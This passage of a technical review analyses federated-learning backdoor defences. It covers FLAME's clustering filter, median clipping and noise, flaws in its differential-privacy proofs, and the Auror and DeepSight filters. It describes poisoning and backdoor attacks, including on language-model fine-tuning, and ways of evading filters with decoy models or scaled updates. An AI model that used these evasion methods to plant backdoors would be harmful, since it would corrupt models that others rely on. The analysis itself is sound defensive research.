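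One simple reading is to divide the number of clients by the link's length. Another is to apply Campello and colleagues' formula as if each group were its own cluster. A group then appears when the next longer link breaks and lasts until its own longest link breaks. Its score is its size times the increase in density between the two breaks.

| Candidate | Longest link | Clients ÷ link length | Campello and colleagues' formula |
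|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0.15 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| a, b, c, d, e | 0.30 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| all seven | 0.50 | 14.0 | 14.0 |

Under the first reading, a–d wins, as it does in the library. Under the second, the root cluster of all seven clients wins narrowly, so both attackers are included. The root has an advantage because its score is counted from a density of zero, while every other candidate's score is counted only from the density at which it separates from a larger group. The hdbscan guide warns about this bias. If the root is ineligible, a–d wins again.

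None of these versions admits e without also admitting x and y. To admit e without them, a version would have to choose the group a–e over both of the others, but that group has only one more client than a–d and a link twice as long.

The first reading would give a very different result from the library for the cloud of 80 honest clients. Dividing by link length gives 510 for the 51 clients at 0.100 and about 792 for the 80 at 0.101, so the algorithm would select the larger group and would not reject any honest client over a difference of 0.001. That seems closer to what a defence should do and to Nguyen and colleagues' aim of rejecting few honest models. Their appendix may be a loose summary of the library. If it is accurate, though, a reimplementation that relies on the library will reject more honest clients than the original did, and comparisons that use it will understate how well FLAME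 preserves accuracy.

### Distances or rows of features

A 100-by-100 table passed to McInnes and colleagues' HDBSCAN library could contain the distances between 100 clients or 100 features for each client. The library treats the table as distances only if the caller sets `metric="precomputed"`. Otherwise, it treats each row as one client's features and, by default, calculates the Euclidean distance between rows.

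If a programmer passes FLAME's cosine distances without this setting, the program still runs and produces plausible clusters. But two clients now count as close if they have similar distances to everyone in the round, whether or not they are close to each other. Suppose 80 honest clients are at a cosine distance of 0.2 from one another, and 20 malicious clients are at a distance of 1 from everybody, including one another:

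| Pair | Cosine distance | Distance between rows |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest clients | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Two malicious clients | 1 | 1.41 |
| One honest and one malicious | 1 | 7.25 |

With real distances as input, a malicious client is no closer to the other attackers than to the honest clients. With rows as input, the malicious clients are about five times closer to one another and form their own group, because they all have the same relationship to the honest majority. The honest clients still form the first majority here, and mistakenly using rows makes the two groups easier to separate. When honest clients are more varied, the two inputs could easily lead to different groups being admitted.

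Passing the updates themselves with the default metric would be a more serious mistake. The library would then cluster by Euclidean distance, which depends on length, so an attacker could change the result by scaling an update. FLAME's appendix describes HDBSCAN building the spanning tree from "the given distances", which corresponds to the `precomputed` setting. A check of whether code implements FLAME's filter should look for this setting and `allow_single_cluster`.

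FedGraph, a defence by Chen and colleagues, deliberately gives HDBSCAN a row of three features for each client, so feature rows aren't always an error. The features measure the client's position in a graph of similar updates.

### Would a larger neighbour count help?

FedGraph uses the same two settings as FLAME, and Chen and colleagues tested what happens when `min_samples` is larger than 1. These are averages over five backdoor attacks, with the figures for 1 taken from their main test on the negative-sentiment task:

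| `min_samples` | Malicious clients rejected | Honest clients rejected | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 2.33% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 2.00% | 0.21% |
| 3 | 93.0% | 4.67% | 0.42% |
| 4 | 89.5% | 5.34% | 6.77% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that performance gradually worsens as the value rises, and that 1 suits language-model fine-tuning because honest updates there vary so much. The table supports the trend from 2 upwards. Detection is slightly better at 2 than at 1, but the difference is only two malicious and two honest models over 20 rounds per attack. If their code counts each client as its own first neighbour, settings of 1 and 2 both give single linkage and should produce the same clusters from the same data.

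The jump in backdoor accuracy at a value of 4 comes mostly from one attack, VPI, which reached 25.77%. The other attacks each reached 5% or less. A value of 4 is also strict with only ten clients. Each honest client has five honest peers, so a core distance to the third or fourth nearest neighbour already depends on most of them. The same value would be much less strict in a round with 100 clients.

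The test is therefore weak evidence about the best value for FLAME, which clusters cosine distances between updates and usually has more clients per round. Raising `min_samples` in FLAME would weaken chaining, because a lone client halfway between two groups has few close neighbours and would get a large core distance. But an honest client with unusual data also has few close neighbours, so this would push it further from the majority.

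## Clipping and noise after the clustering

After filtering, FLAME shortens the longest updates, averages the remaining models and adds Gaussian noise to the result. Nguyen and colleagues support these steps with experiments and a proof that the noise removes any remaining backdoor. The proof has gaps and doesn't cover neural networks or the noise levels they used, so the case for clipping and noise depends on the experiments.

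### How the server computes the new global model

The server first measures the length of every client's update, $e_i = \|W_i - G\|$. The clipping bound $S_t$ is the median of these lengths over all $n$ clients in the round, including those the filter rejected. The server then multiplies each admitted update by

$$\min\left(1, \frac{S_t}{e_i}\right)$$

An update no longer than $S_t$ stays as it is, and a longer one shrinks to exactly $S_t$. If the filter admits $L$ clients, the new global model is

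$$G_t^* = G + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i\ \text{admitted}} \min\left(1, \frac{S_t}{e_i}\right)(W_i - G) + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad \sigma = \lambda S_t$$

The last term is a separate random draw for each parameter, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the noise factor.

Suppose five clients send updates with lengths 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 5.0, and the last client is an attacker who has scaled up a backdoor. The median length is 1.0.

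| Length before | Factor | Length after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 1.0 |
| 5.0 | 0.20 | 1.0 |

If all five clients pass the filter, clipping cuts the attacker's share of the total update length from 57% to 21%, close to an equal share of 20%. If the filter rejects the attacker, the bound is still 1.0 because the median covers all five clients. It would be 0.95 if the median covered only the four admitted clients.

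That difference is small, but there is a good reason to include the rejected clients in the median. FLAME assumes that most of the clients in a round are honest, but the filter can admit a group that is mostly malicious. In the BadNets run from the FedGraph paper described earlier, the admitted group contained on average about 3.7 malicious models and 2.4 honest ones. The attackers would usually have controlled a median taken over that group alone.

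Nguyen and colleagues wanted a clipping bound that the attacker cannot influence. Setting the bound $S_t$ to the median update length guarantees only that it lies between the lengths of the shortest and longest honest updates. If three honest clients send updates of length 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 and two attackers send updates of length 5.0, the bound is 1.0. If the attackers send very short updates instead, it is 0.8. In a round with 100 clients, 40 attackers sending long updates can raise the bound until about five-sixths of the honest updates fall below it. The attackers' influence matters most when honest lengths vary a lot.

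Clipping to the median also shortens honest updates when there is no attack, because nearly half of all updates are longer than the median. In every round, the server shortens the admitted updates that exceed the median, especially those from honest clients whose data would change the model most.

### How much noise the server adds

A noise factor of 0.001 sounds negligible, but the server adds noise to every parameter. For $p$ parameters, the expected length of the noise vector is very close to $\sigma\sqrt{p}$, or $\lambda\sqrt{p}$ times the clipping bound:

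| Task | Parameters | Noise factor | Length of the noise vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (CIFAR-10) | 2.7 million | 0.001 | 1.6 $S_t$ |
| Word prediction (Reddit) | 20 million | 0.001 | 4.5 $S_t$ |
| Intrusion detection (household devices) | 507,000 | 0.01 | 7.1 $S_t$ |

None of the clipped updates is longer than $S_t$, so their average can't be either. In all three tasks, the noise therefore moves the global model further than the clients' training does.

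The model can remain accurate despite the noise because the noise is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance. Along the direction of the average update, its standard deviation is only $\lambda S_t$, which for CIFAR-10 is a thousandth of the clipping bound. The remaining noise is spread over millions of other directions, most of which may have little effect on the main task.

The noise is also small compared with the shift an attacker can cause. Suppose the filter admits 100 clients and one is malicious, with an update of length $S_t$. That client moves the average by $0.01\,S_t$, ten times the standard deviation of the CIFAR-10 noise in that direction. If one model in seven is malicious, as in the CIFAR-10 test mentioned earlier, attackers who all push the same way could move the average by up to $0.14\,S_t$, or 140 times the standard deviation.

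The noise therefore has to disturb the rest of the network in a way that damages the backdoor more than the main task, since it can't cancel the attackers' change. This could plausibly happen because honest clients train the noised model on ordinary data in the next round. That training repairs damage to the main task, but without examples of the trigger, honest clients have no reason to repair the backdoor. The attackers have both the examples and the reason, and can repair it if the server picks them again. Backdoors from different attacks can also differ in how fragile they are, so a general proof would be valuable.

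The size of the noise also makes a small inconsistency in the pseudocode important. Clients start training from the noised global model, and the pseudocode measures the lengths of their updates from that model, but the clipping line uses the symbol for the global model before noise. This is probably a misprint. A programmer who followed it literally would count the previous round's noise as part of every client's update, and on these figures the noise is usually longer than the update itself.

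### What differential privacy guarantees

The proof borrows from differential privacy, a standard for limiting what the output of a computation can reveal about any one person's data. Let $M$ be a randomised algorithm, such as a training procedure that outputs a model. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one record and any set $O$ of possible outputs,

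$$\Pr[M(D_1) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2) \in O] + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5% of its previous value. Larger values of $\varepsilon$ allow larger changes, and $\delta$ allows for rare failures.

The usual way to meet this condition is to add Gaussian noise to the output. The amount depends on the sensitivity $\Delta$, which is the furthest the output can move when one record changes. The classical formula is

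$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

FLAME uses the same formula with $S_t$ in place of $\Delta$, so its noise factor is $\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$.

In Theorem 1, Nguyen and colleagues claim that a global model with this much noise is "backdoor-free". Their argument has four steps:

1. A differentially private training procedure produces much the same model from poisoned data as from clean data, so the model has no backdoor.
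2. Adding enough noise to each local model would therefore remove its backdoor, and an average of clean models is clean.
3. Adding noise to each local model is equivalent to adding a suitable amount to their average.
4. The suitable amount has standard deviation $\lambda S_t$.

### Does differential privacy remove backdoors?

Differentially private training can prevent a backdoor if $\varepsilon$ is small and the attacker changes only a few records. Suppose a model trained privately on clean data gives the attacker's output on some trigger 10% of the time. With $\delta = 0$, changing one record can raise this to at most $10\% \times e^{\varepsilon}$, which stays below one half if $\varepsilon$ is less than about 1.6. A majority vote over many models trained this way would then still give the right answer. If the attacker changes $c$ records, $c\varepsilon$ replaces $\varepsilon$ in the bound,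 so protection against 40 poisoned records would require $\varepsilon$ below about 0.04.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) develops this idea into a robustness certificate. The method randomises both the training and the test input and takes the most common prediction. It then compares the probabilities of the two leading answers with the curve of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pairs that the procedure satisfies. If the margin is large enough, no attacker can change the prediction while staying within stated limits on the number of training examples added or removed and the size of the change to the test input. The method requires training many models, and the guarantee can reduce accuracy. The experiments used only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

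FLAME trains one global model and does not use voting. The attacker it considers can poison any number of examples on the malicious clients and use a trigger of any size. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) derives robustness certificates for federated learning, but only for a bounded number of malicious users or examples. In its experiments, more privacy didn't always strengthen the certificate for a prediction, because the noise that protects against poisoning also makes the model less accurate.

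For the claim that noise removes backdoors, Nguyen and colleagues rely on Du, Jia and Song (2019), who study private training in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*. Their theorem treats poisoned examples as outliers. An outlier is an example on which even the best possible model has a loss at least $T$ above average, with all losses between 0 and 1. If a private procedure trains on $n$ normal examples and $c$ outliers, then with probability at least $1-\gamma$ the gap between its expected loss on an outlier and on normal data is at least

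$$T - 2\left(\xi + \sqrt{\frac{n(e^{\varepsilon}-1+\delta)^2}{2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}} + e^{c\varepsilon} - 1 + c\,e^{c\varepsilon}\delta\right)$$

Here $\xi$ measures how far private training falls short of the best model. A large gap is good because a high loss on the poisoned examples means the model hasn't learned them. But the bound is useful only if it is positive. Since $T$ can't exceed 1, $e^{c\varepsilon} - 1$ alone must be less than one half, so $c\varepsilon$ must be less than about 0.41. With 40 poisoned examples, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.01 or lower, and the other terms make the requirement stricter. Du and colleagues point out that $\varepsilon$ must be smaller when there are more outliers.

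In their procedure, the trainer clips the gradient of each example and adds noise at every training step. FLAME's server adds noise only after the clients have finished training, and it can't control how a malicious client trains.

The paper that Nguyen and colleagues cite for the effect of noise gives a reason to doubt that noise matters most, because clipping provided nearly all of the protection against backdoors in its experiment. The experiment planted a four-pixel trigger in 1% of the MNIST training images. The backdoor worked 97.12% of the time without any defence, 0.35% with gradient clipping alone, and between 0.28% and 0.37% with clipping and four different levels of noise. With 5% of the images poisoned, clipping alone reduced backdoor accuracy from 98.1% to 0.3%, and noise again made no visible difference. However, this was a small test on an easy dataset, and clipping each example's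 gradient is much more intrusive than clipping a client's finished update.

### From noise on each client to noise on the average

Nguyen and colleagues call it obvious that an average of clean models is clean, and add that one can prove it if the aggregation rule tolerates arbitrary malicious models. A plain mean does not tolerate them. Averaging the parameters of neural networks also does not average their behaviour, although unexpected behaviour is less likely when all clients start from the same model.

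The equivalence between local and global noise is sound. If client $i$'s model receives independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the noise on the average of $n$ models has variance

$$\sigma_G^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2 = \lambda^2 \cdot \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i^2$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the sensitivity of client $i$'s model. (One line of the published proof has $1/n$ instead of $1/n^2$, but the next line has it right.)

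The trouble comes when they replace everything after $\lambda^2$ with $S_t^2$. If every sensitivity equals $S_t$, the sum is $nS_t^2$ and the result is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\cdot nS_t^2 = \frac{S_t^2}{n}$$

With 100 clients, the standard deviation should then be $0.1\,\lambda S_t$, a tenth of what FLAME adds. The typical sensitivity would have to be ten times the clipping bound to reach $S_t^2$, and nothing in the proof supports that, so the amount of noise in Theorem 1 doesn't follow from the derivation. The error leads to more noise, which is safer against backdoors but worse for accuracy. It may make little difference in practice if the designers tune the noise factor by experiment.

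A more basic problem with using $S_t$ as a sensitivity is that the length of an update measures how far training moved the model, while sensitivity measures how much the result would change if one record were different. A client with ten thousand redundant examples may send a long update that hardly depends on any one of them. Nguyen and colleagues present the link between length and sensitivity as a hypothesis and offer Theorem 2 to support it.

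### Why the proof is limited to linear models

Theorem 2 is the claim that backdoored models have high sensitivity if they are far from honest models in angle or have large parameters. If it were true, filtering and clipping would remove the most sensitive models, and the server would need less noise for the rest. The proof considers a linear model, whose output for an input $x$ is

$$f(w; x) = w \cdot x = |w|\,|x| \cos\theta$$

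where $w$ is the vector of parameters. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an attack that changes $|w|$ or $\theta$ changes the output, so the model has high sensitivity.

In the proof, $\theta$ is the angle between the parameters and the input, whereas FLAME's filter measures angles between different clients' models. The output can also stay the same when the parameters change. If $w$ goes from $(1,0)$ to $(1,5)$, it becomes about five times as long and turns by about 79 degrees, but the output for the input $(1,0)$ stays 1. The paper defines sensitivity by comparing the results of training on two datasets that differ in one element, so even when the output does change, that change is not sensitivity in this sense.

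These are problems even for linear models, and the networks in the FLAME tests aren't linear. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a formal proof of this kind for deep networks is an open problem even when one party holds all the data, so they rely on experiments for such networks.

### What an epsilon of 3,705 means

The values of $\varepsilon$ used to set FLAME's noise factors are very large. Nguyen and colleagues describe them as standard parameters, but with $\varepsilon = 3705$, differential privacy allows an attack to increase the probability of an outcome by a factor of $e^{3705}$, a number with 1,610 digits. Since no probability can exceed 1, this bound does not restrict any outcome that has a realistic chance of happening without the attack.

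The formula for $\sigma$ doesn't apply at such values either. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, state it for $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 and show that it can't extend to arbitrarily large values. They prove that, except when $\delta$ is close to one half or more, large values of $\varepsilon$ require

$$\sigma \ge \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}$$

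They also derive an exact condition for any $\varepsilon$. The comparison below takes $\Delta = S_t$, as in Theorem 1. Its last column uses the exact condition with the $\delta$ implied by FLAME's formula (about 0.0002 to 0.0013).

| Task | Reported $\varepsilon$ | FLAME's noise factor | Minimum for that $\varepsilon$ | Actual $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 3,705 | 0.001 | 0.0116 | about 500,000 |
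| Word prediction | 4,191 | 0.001 | 0.0109 | about 500,000 |
| Intrusion detection | 395 | 0.01 | 0.0356 | about 5,300 |

On its own assumptions, then, FLAME adds too little noise to satisfy even the reported values.

Using a smaller sensitivity than $S_t$ would still leave FLAME with a weak guarantee. If the server averages 100 clipped updates, replacing one client moves the average by at most $0.02\,S_t$, provided that the replacement does not change the clipping bound or the set of clients that the filter admits. In FLAME, it could change both. With this smaller sensitivity, $\varepsilon$ for one malicious client and one round would be about 260 for image classification and about 8 for intrusion detection. Even a value of 8 lets a probability rise almost 3,000-fold, and the intrusion-detection tests had dozens of malicious clients over many rounds.

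It isn't clear how to choose $\varepsilon$ for a new task. Nguyen and colleagues say that it depends on the median size of the clients' datasets and on the size of the model, and that the server can determine it empirically, but they give no formula. Their noise factors, unlike their values of $\varepsilon$, are round numbers. This suggests that they chose the noise factors by experiment and calculated $\varepsilon$ afterwards.

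An operator who deploys FLAME will probably have to try several noise factors, although the FLAME paper presents the method as a way to estimate the necessary noise without extensive testing. The operator can easily measure main-task accuracy if the server has some test data. Measuring backdoor accuracy requires a trigger, and the operator doesn't know the attacker's. At best, the operator can plant backdoors in a simulation and hope that a real one is no harder to remove.

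### What the experiments show about each step

The main experiment on this question used traffic from household devices, with 40 malicious clients out of 100. Nguyen and colleagues added noise at three fixed levels to a model without any other defence, to one with filtering, and to one with filtering and clipping. Each cell below gives backdoor accuracy (BA) followed by main-task accuracy (MA):

| $\sigma$ | Noise alone | Noise and filtering | Noise, filtering and clipping |
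|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

Noise alone is a bad defence here, but clustering, clipping and noise together remove the backdoor at the lowest noise level with no loss of main task accuracy (MA).

Nguyen and colleagues take this as confirmation of Theorem 2, but a simpler explanation for the effect of filtering may be that the filter admitted no malicious models, which left no backdoor for the noise to remove. The filter did admit none in other tests on the same data with similar attacks. The comparison has no run with filtering and zero noise, which would have settled whether filtering alone was enough.

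The experiment also doesn't show that clipping reduces the noise needed against backdoors, since BA is already 0% in every run with filtering. Clipping does have a large effect on MA. At $\sigma = 0.01$, filtering lowers MA from 100% to 80.5%, and adding clipping restores it to 100% with the same noise. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain this. After the filter has rejected many honest clients, a few long updates may dominate the average unless the server clips them.

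A second experiment on the same kind of data compared ways of setting the clipping bound. With a fixed bound of 0.5, both BA and MA were 0%. With a fixed bound of 10, BA reached 100% once at least 35% of each malicious client's training data was poisoned. With the median as the bound, BA stayed at 0% and MA stayed high. Nguyen and colleagues also tried half the median and one and a half times the median, and concluded that the median gave the best balance.

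This is good evidence against those two fixed bounds. Any fixed bound is hard to set well, because honest updates get shorter as training goes on. If it is loose enough for the early rounds, attackers have room to scale up their updates later, but tightening it to suit the late rounds makes early training very slow. Setting the bound to the median update length avoids having to guess a schedule in advance, and it makes the noise shrink along with the updates.

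FLAME also reports a comparison on CIFAR-10 with a naive combination of clustering, clipping and noise. This version replaced HDBSCAN with K-means, which divides points into a preset number of groups, and used a fixed clipping bound of 1.0 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Its BA was 51.9% and its MA was 60.24%, compared with 0% and 89.87% for FLAME.

All three components differ, so the result doesn't show which one made the difference. Relative to the clipping bound, the naive combination adds ten times as much noise as FLAME does, and its noise vector is about 16 times as long as the longest clipped update. Yet over half of the trigger inputs still produced the attacker's output. If the filter admits enough malicious models, heavy noise can ruin the main task before it removes the backdoor.

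There is better evidence that clipping and noise help when the filter fails. On CIFAR-10, the filter let some malicious models through, but the final backdoor accuracy (BA) was still 0%. In a test with malicious models designed to blend in with honest ones, BA was 100% with filtering alone and 0% with clipping and noise as well. Neither result separates the effect of clipping from that of noise. When Nguyen and colleagues varied only the noise factor, in image classification and intrusion detection, more noise lowered both BA and main-task accuracy (MA), so noise seems to have some effect of its own.

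Independent experiments also support the general approach. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) tested having clients add noise before sending anything and having the server add it during aggregation. Both methods protected against backdoors better than the other defences in the comparison, although the loss of accuracy varied. The study predates FLAME and doesn't test its combination of steps or its much smaller noise factors.

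## Auror, DeepSight and later clustering filters

Other filters besides FLAME's sort clients into groups and reject some of them. The designer of such a filter has to decide what to compare between clients, how many groups to allow and which groups to trust. Shen, Tople and Saxena made these choices in *AUROR* (2016) for an earlier form of collaborative training. Nguyen and colleagues use Auror as an example of the clustering they wanted FLAME to avoid. Rieger and colleagues presented DeepSight a few months before FLAME. Like FLAME, it runs HDBSCAN, but it accepts clusters for a different reason.

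| Filter | What it compares | Groups allowed | Groups it trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auror | Each parameter's gradient, separately | Two per parameter | The larger one |
| FLAME | Angles between whole updates | One, plus outliers | The majority cluster |
| DeepSight | Changes to the output layer, and outputs on random inputs | As many as HDBSCAN finds | Every cluster in which fewer than a third of the members look suspicious |

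### Auror's two groups per parameter

Shen and colleagues studied a system in which each user trains on private data, adds random noise to the resulting gradients for privacy, and uploads them to a server. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change training should make to each parameter.

The attackers in Auror's tests want the global model to misread a whole class, for example every handwritten 1 as a 3, and don't use a hidden trigger. Each malicious user fills its training set with copies of the source digit and labels them all as the target. In a test with 30 users who had 2,000 images each, the attack worked on 96% of source digits on average when 30% of the users were malicious, and on 65% when 10% were.

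Auror relies on the observation that this kind of poisoning strongly affects some parameters and hardly touches others. It works in four steps:

1. For each parameter, split the users into two groups with K-means. This algorithm places two centres, assigns each user to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its users and repeats.
2. If the two centres are further apart than a threshold $\alpha$, call the parameter indicative. Ignore all the others.
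3. For each indicative parameter, mark the users in the smaller group as suspicious.
4. Remove every user marked on more than half of the indicative parameters, and train the model again without them.

Requiring repeated marking protects honest users from being removed because of chance on a single parameter. When attackers tried to make the model classify 7s as 8s, Auror found 64 indicative parameters. Two honest users landed in the smaller group on three of them, far short of the 33 needed for removal. All the indicative parameters were in the output layer, which Shen and colleagues attribute to that layer's strong influence on the result.

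Auror identified every malicious user in tests on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with 10%, 20% and 30% of users malicious. The retrained models gave the attacker's answer less than 5% of the time. Compared with training without an attack, accuracy fell by 0, 1 and 3 percentage points respectively on the digits and didn't fall at all on the traffic signs. With 30% malicious users and no defence, the model classified 79% of bicycle-crossing signs as wild-animal crossings.

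These conditions favoured the defence. The users split a single dataset evenly, so honest users had little reason to differ, and malicious users trained only on mislabelled images.

### Does evading Auror weaken the attack?

Shen and colleagues also considered attackers who try to stay under the threshold $\alpha$ by using fewer malicious users or poisoning less of each user's data. They argue that either choice makes the attack too weak to matter. This argument is an early version of the adversary's dilemma, which FLAME and DeepSight also rely on.

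Auror's tests with fewer malicious users support the argument. On the digits, Auror still detected a single malicious user among 30 every time. On the traffic signs, it detected a lone attacker only 60% of the time, but the attack succeeded on just 3% of the targeted signs.

Poisoning less data worked better for the attacker. These are the results for turning 5s into 3s:

| Malicious users | Poisoned share of their data | Malicious users detected | Attack success |
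|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 100% | 21% |
| 10% | 14% | 33% | 21% |
| 20% | 20% | 100% | 45% |
| 20% | 14% | 0% | 34% |
| 30% | 20% | 100% | 68% |
| 30% | 14% | 74% | 54% |

The success figures appear to describe the attack before Auror removes anyone, since they stay high even when it detects every attacker. In the fourth row it detects nobody, so the attack keeps its full 34% success rate. Shen and colleagues consider this low enough to call the attack a failure. That seems generous, since a third of the targeted digits are misclassified and evading detection lowered the success rate by only 11 points.

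The trade-off doesn't appear on the traffic signs. With 20% of users malicious, poisoning 90% of their data led to 100% detection and 22% attack success. Poisoning 50% led to 33% detection and 31% success, so the attack that was harder to detect was also more successful. The difference in success may be due to chance, because results varied widely (from 1.6% to 57.8% in the first setting). But the data give little support to the paper's claim of a strong guarantee against evasion.

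### FLAME's objections to two groups

Nguyen and colleagues object that a filter with a fixed number of groups fails against an attacker who plants at least that many backdoors. They cite the pigeonhole principle. With two different backdoors there are three kinds of model, counting the honest ones, so a filter with two groups must put two kinds in the same group.

The principle doesn't determine which two kinds of model share a group. If the two kinds of backdoored model do, the other group contains only honest models and the filter works. The attacker must therefore get the honest models grouped with one kind of backdoored model, and decoys can do this.

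Suppose that, for one parameter, 75 honest clients have the value 0, 20 backdoored clients have the value 1 and 5 decoys have the value 10. K-means looks for the split with the smallest total squared distance between clients and their group's centre:

| Split | Total squared distance |
|---|---|
| Honest and backdoored together, decoys alone | 15.8 |
| Honest alone, backdoored and decoys together | 324 |

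The clustering algorithm chooses the first split by a wide margin, so a filter that keeps the larger group rejects the attacker's five decoys and admits the 20 backdoored clients. In this example, the decoys need to be only about three times as far from the honest clients as the backdoored clients are.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate an attack with decoys in which K-means with two groups puts the backdoored models in with the honest ones. Rieger and colleagues tested such an attack on traffic from household devices, where 5 of the 25 malicious clients sent random models, and K-means again accepted the backdoored models from the others. HDBSCAN restricted to a single cluster, as in FLAME, rejected the backdoored models despite the decoys, but also rejected many honest clients. Without a fixed number of clusters, HDBSCAN separated all the groups.

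Auror clusters one parameter at a time, rather than whole models as in FLAME's illustration, and counts how often each user is in the smaller group. Decoys should still work against Auror if they take extreme values on most parameters, because they will then usually be in the smaller group.

Both Darmstadt papers also tested their own implementations of Auror against constrain-and-scale, which trains malicious models to stay close to the global model. Backdoor accuracy was 100% on every dataset. Rieger and colleagues' figures for the word-prediction data imply that Auror rejected no clients. On the device traffic, where 25 of 100 clients were malicious, precision was 0% and negative predictive value was 70.2%. These figures are consistent with Auror rejecting 16 clients, all honest, and admitting every attacker.

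In Nguyen and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, Auror did worse than no defence. Backdoor accuracy rose from 81.9% to 100%, and main-task accuracy fell from 89.8% to 26.1%. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a filter that removes honest clients but keeps attackers raises the attackers' share of the remaining clients. However, these attackers were stronger than the ones Auror was built for, since Shen and colleagues assumed that malicious users tamper only with their data.

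The other objection is that K-means always returns two groups, even when all the clients are honest, so a filter that always rejects the smaller group will then reject honest clients. Nguyen and colleagues criticise existing clustering defences for this, and cite Auror as one of them.

Auror treats a parameter as indicative only if its cluster centres are more than $\alpha$ apart, and if no parameter is indicative, it removes no users. Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult. If it is too low, Auror can remove honest users, and if it is too high, attackers get through. Shen and colleagues used 0.02 for the digits and 0.0045 for the traffic signs, and say that the right value depends on how the training data is distributed, which the server can't see.

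FLAME is open to the same criticism. A filter that accepts only the first cluster to reach a majority can reject nearly half the updates in a round even when every client is honest, as in the earlier example of 80 clients. Auror, by contrast, can accept every update in such a round if its threshold is set well.

### FLAME with up to eight backdoors

FLAME handles multiple backdoors better because its filter rejects everything outside the majority cluster, no matter how many groups the attackers form.

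To test this, Nguyen and colleagues used device traffic and 100 clients, 40 of them malicious. Each backdoor was meant to hide a different type of attack by Mirai, malware that infects household devices. They split the malicious clients equally among one, two, four or eight backdoors, which left five clients per backdoor when there were eight. They also ran the system with no backdoor. Backdoor accuracy was 0% in every case.

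The filter's precision was 95.2% and its negative predictive value was 100%, which corresponds to rejecting all 40 attackers and two of the 60 honest clients. These figures can't include the run with no backdoor, because it had no attackers to reject. In another test, each of the 40 malicious clients planted four backdoors at once, and FLAME again removed them all.

This is convincing evidence that splitting the attackers into groups doesn't defeat FLAME's filter. It is less useful for comparing FLAME with Auror, since Nguyen and colleagues don't report running a two-group filter in the same test. The honest clients were also similar enough for 58 of them to fit into one cluster, whereas the filter rejected many of the more varied Reddit users.

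### What DeepSight reads from the output layer

Rieger and colleagues designed DeepSight to tell a backdoored model from an honest one trained on unusual data by estimating what each client trained on. Distance alone can't separate the two, because both kinds of model are far from the majority.

It starts with the output layer, where each neuron stands for one possible answer. Training on an example labelled "delicious" changes the parameters of the "delicious" neuron more than those of the others. A client that trains on many such examples will have changed that neuron a great deal by the end of the round. The size of the change to output neuron $i$, which Rieger and colleagues call its energy, is

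$$E_i = |\Delta b_i| + \sum_h |\Delta w_{i,h}|$$

where $\Delta b_i$ is the change in the neuron's bias and $\Delta w_{i,h}$ the change in its connection to neuron $h$ of the layer before. The normalised update energy, or NEUP, is this neuron's share of the total after squaring:

$$C_i = \frac{E_i^2}{\sum_j E_j^2}$$

A client's NEUPs sum to 1 and roughly indicate how often each label occurred in its data. An attacker who scales its update by $\gamma$ multiplies every $E_i^2$ by $\gamma^2$, but this factor cancels in the normalization, as scaling does in cosine distance.

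The next measure, threshold exceedings, counts how many output neurons changed substantially. If $P$ is the number of possible answers, a neuron counts when

$$C_i > \max\left(0.01, \tfrac{1}{P}\right) \cdot C_{\max}$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the client's largest NEUP. For a model with at least 100 answers the factor is 0.01. Since NEUPs are proportional to squared energies, this means that a neuron counts if its energy is more than a tenth of the largest.

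Suppose a model has five possible answers, so the factor is 0.2:

| Client | Energies of the five neurons | NEUPs | Threshold | Exceedings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 0.33, 0.21, 0.21, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.07 | 5 |
| Malicious | 10, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.91, 0.04, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.18 | 1 |

DeepSight flags a client as suspicious if its count is below half the median count for the round. If the median here is 5, the malicious client's count falls below the limit of 2.5.

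The reasoning is that a backdoor is a much narrower task than the model's main task. A word-prediction model has to learn 50,000 words, but a backdoor may consist of one sentence. If that sentence makes up half of a malicious client's training data, half of the client's labels come from the few words in it.

The last measure, division differences or DDifs, uses the model's outputs instead of its parameters. Training on many examples of one label tends to make the model favour that label on any input, even a meaningless one. The server has no real data, so it feeds $N = 20{,}000$ random inputs $s_m$ to each local model $W$ and to the global model $G$, and averages the ratio of their predictions for each answer $i$:

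$$\text{DDif}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\frac{f(s_m; W)_i}{f(s_m; G)_i}$$

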